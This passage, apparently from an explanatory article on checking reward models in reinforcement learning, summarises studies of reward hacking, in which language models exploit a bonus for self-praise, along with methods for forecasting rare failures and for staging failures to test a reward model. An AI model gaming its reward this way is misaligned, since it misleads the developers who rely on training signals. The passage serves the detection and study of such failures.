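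In experiments with language models, the delay varied widely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes eight training set-ups that deliberately included a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The models began to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps in six set-ups, and never did in the other two. The researchers suspect that the rewarded behaviour was too rare in those two, and that longer training might have uncovered it. A policy that looks safe early in training may therefore not have found the flaw in its reward yet.

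Statistical methods can estimate how often some unseen failures would occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports useful forecasts of how often queries would trigger a behaviour that did not appear during evaluation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk for each query in a test set and uses the results to predict the highest risk among new queries. Another approach, importance sampling, tests the situations most likely to cause failures and then corrects the estimate for that selection. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that this can be dangerous when the failures are severe, because it causes many of them. This is less of a concern in a simulator.

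These methods estimate how often a fixed system will fail, but the check also requires knowing how the reward model would score the failure. An engineer could find out by staging the failure, for example by steering a simulated robot to each drawer and scoring the videos. The staged attempts might not look like the ones a trained policy would produce, but they would have shown that Robometer confused the drawers even if the starting policy had never touched the upper one.

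Staging works only for failures that somebody has thought of. The labels in the check have the same limit, because a kind of failure without its own label counts as an "other failure", where its high scores can go unnoticed among hundreds of low ones. Watching the failures that the reward model scores highest would help find such cases without naming them in advance, if the policy has produced at least one.
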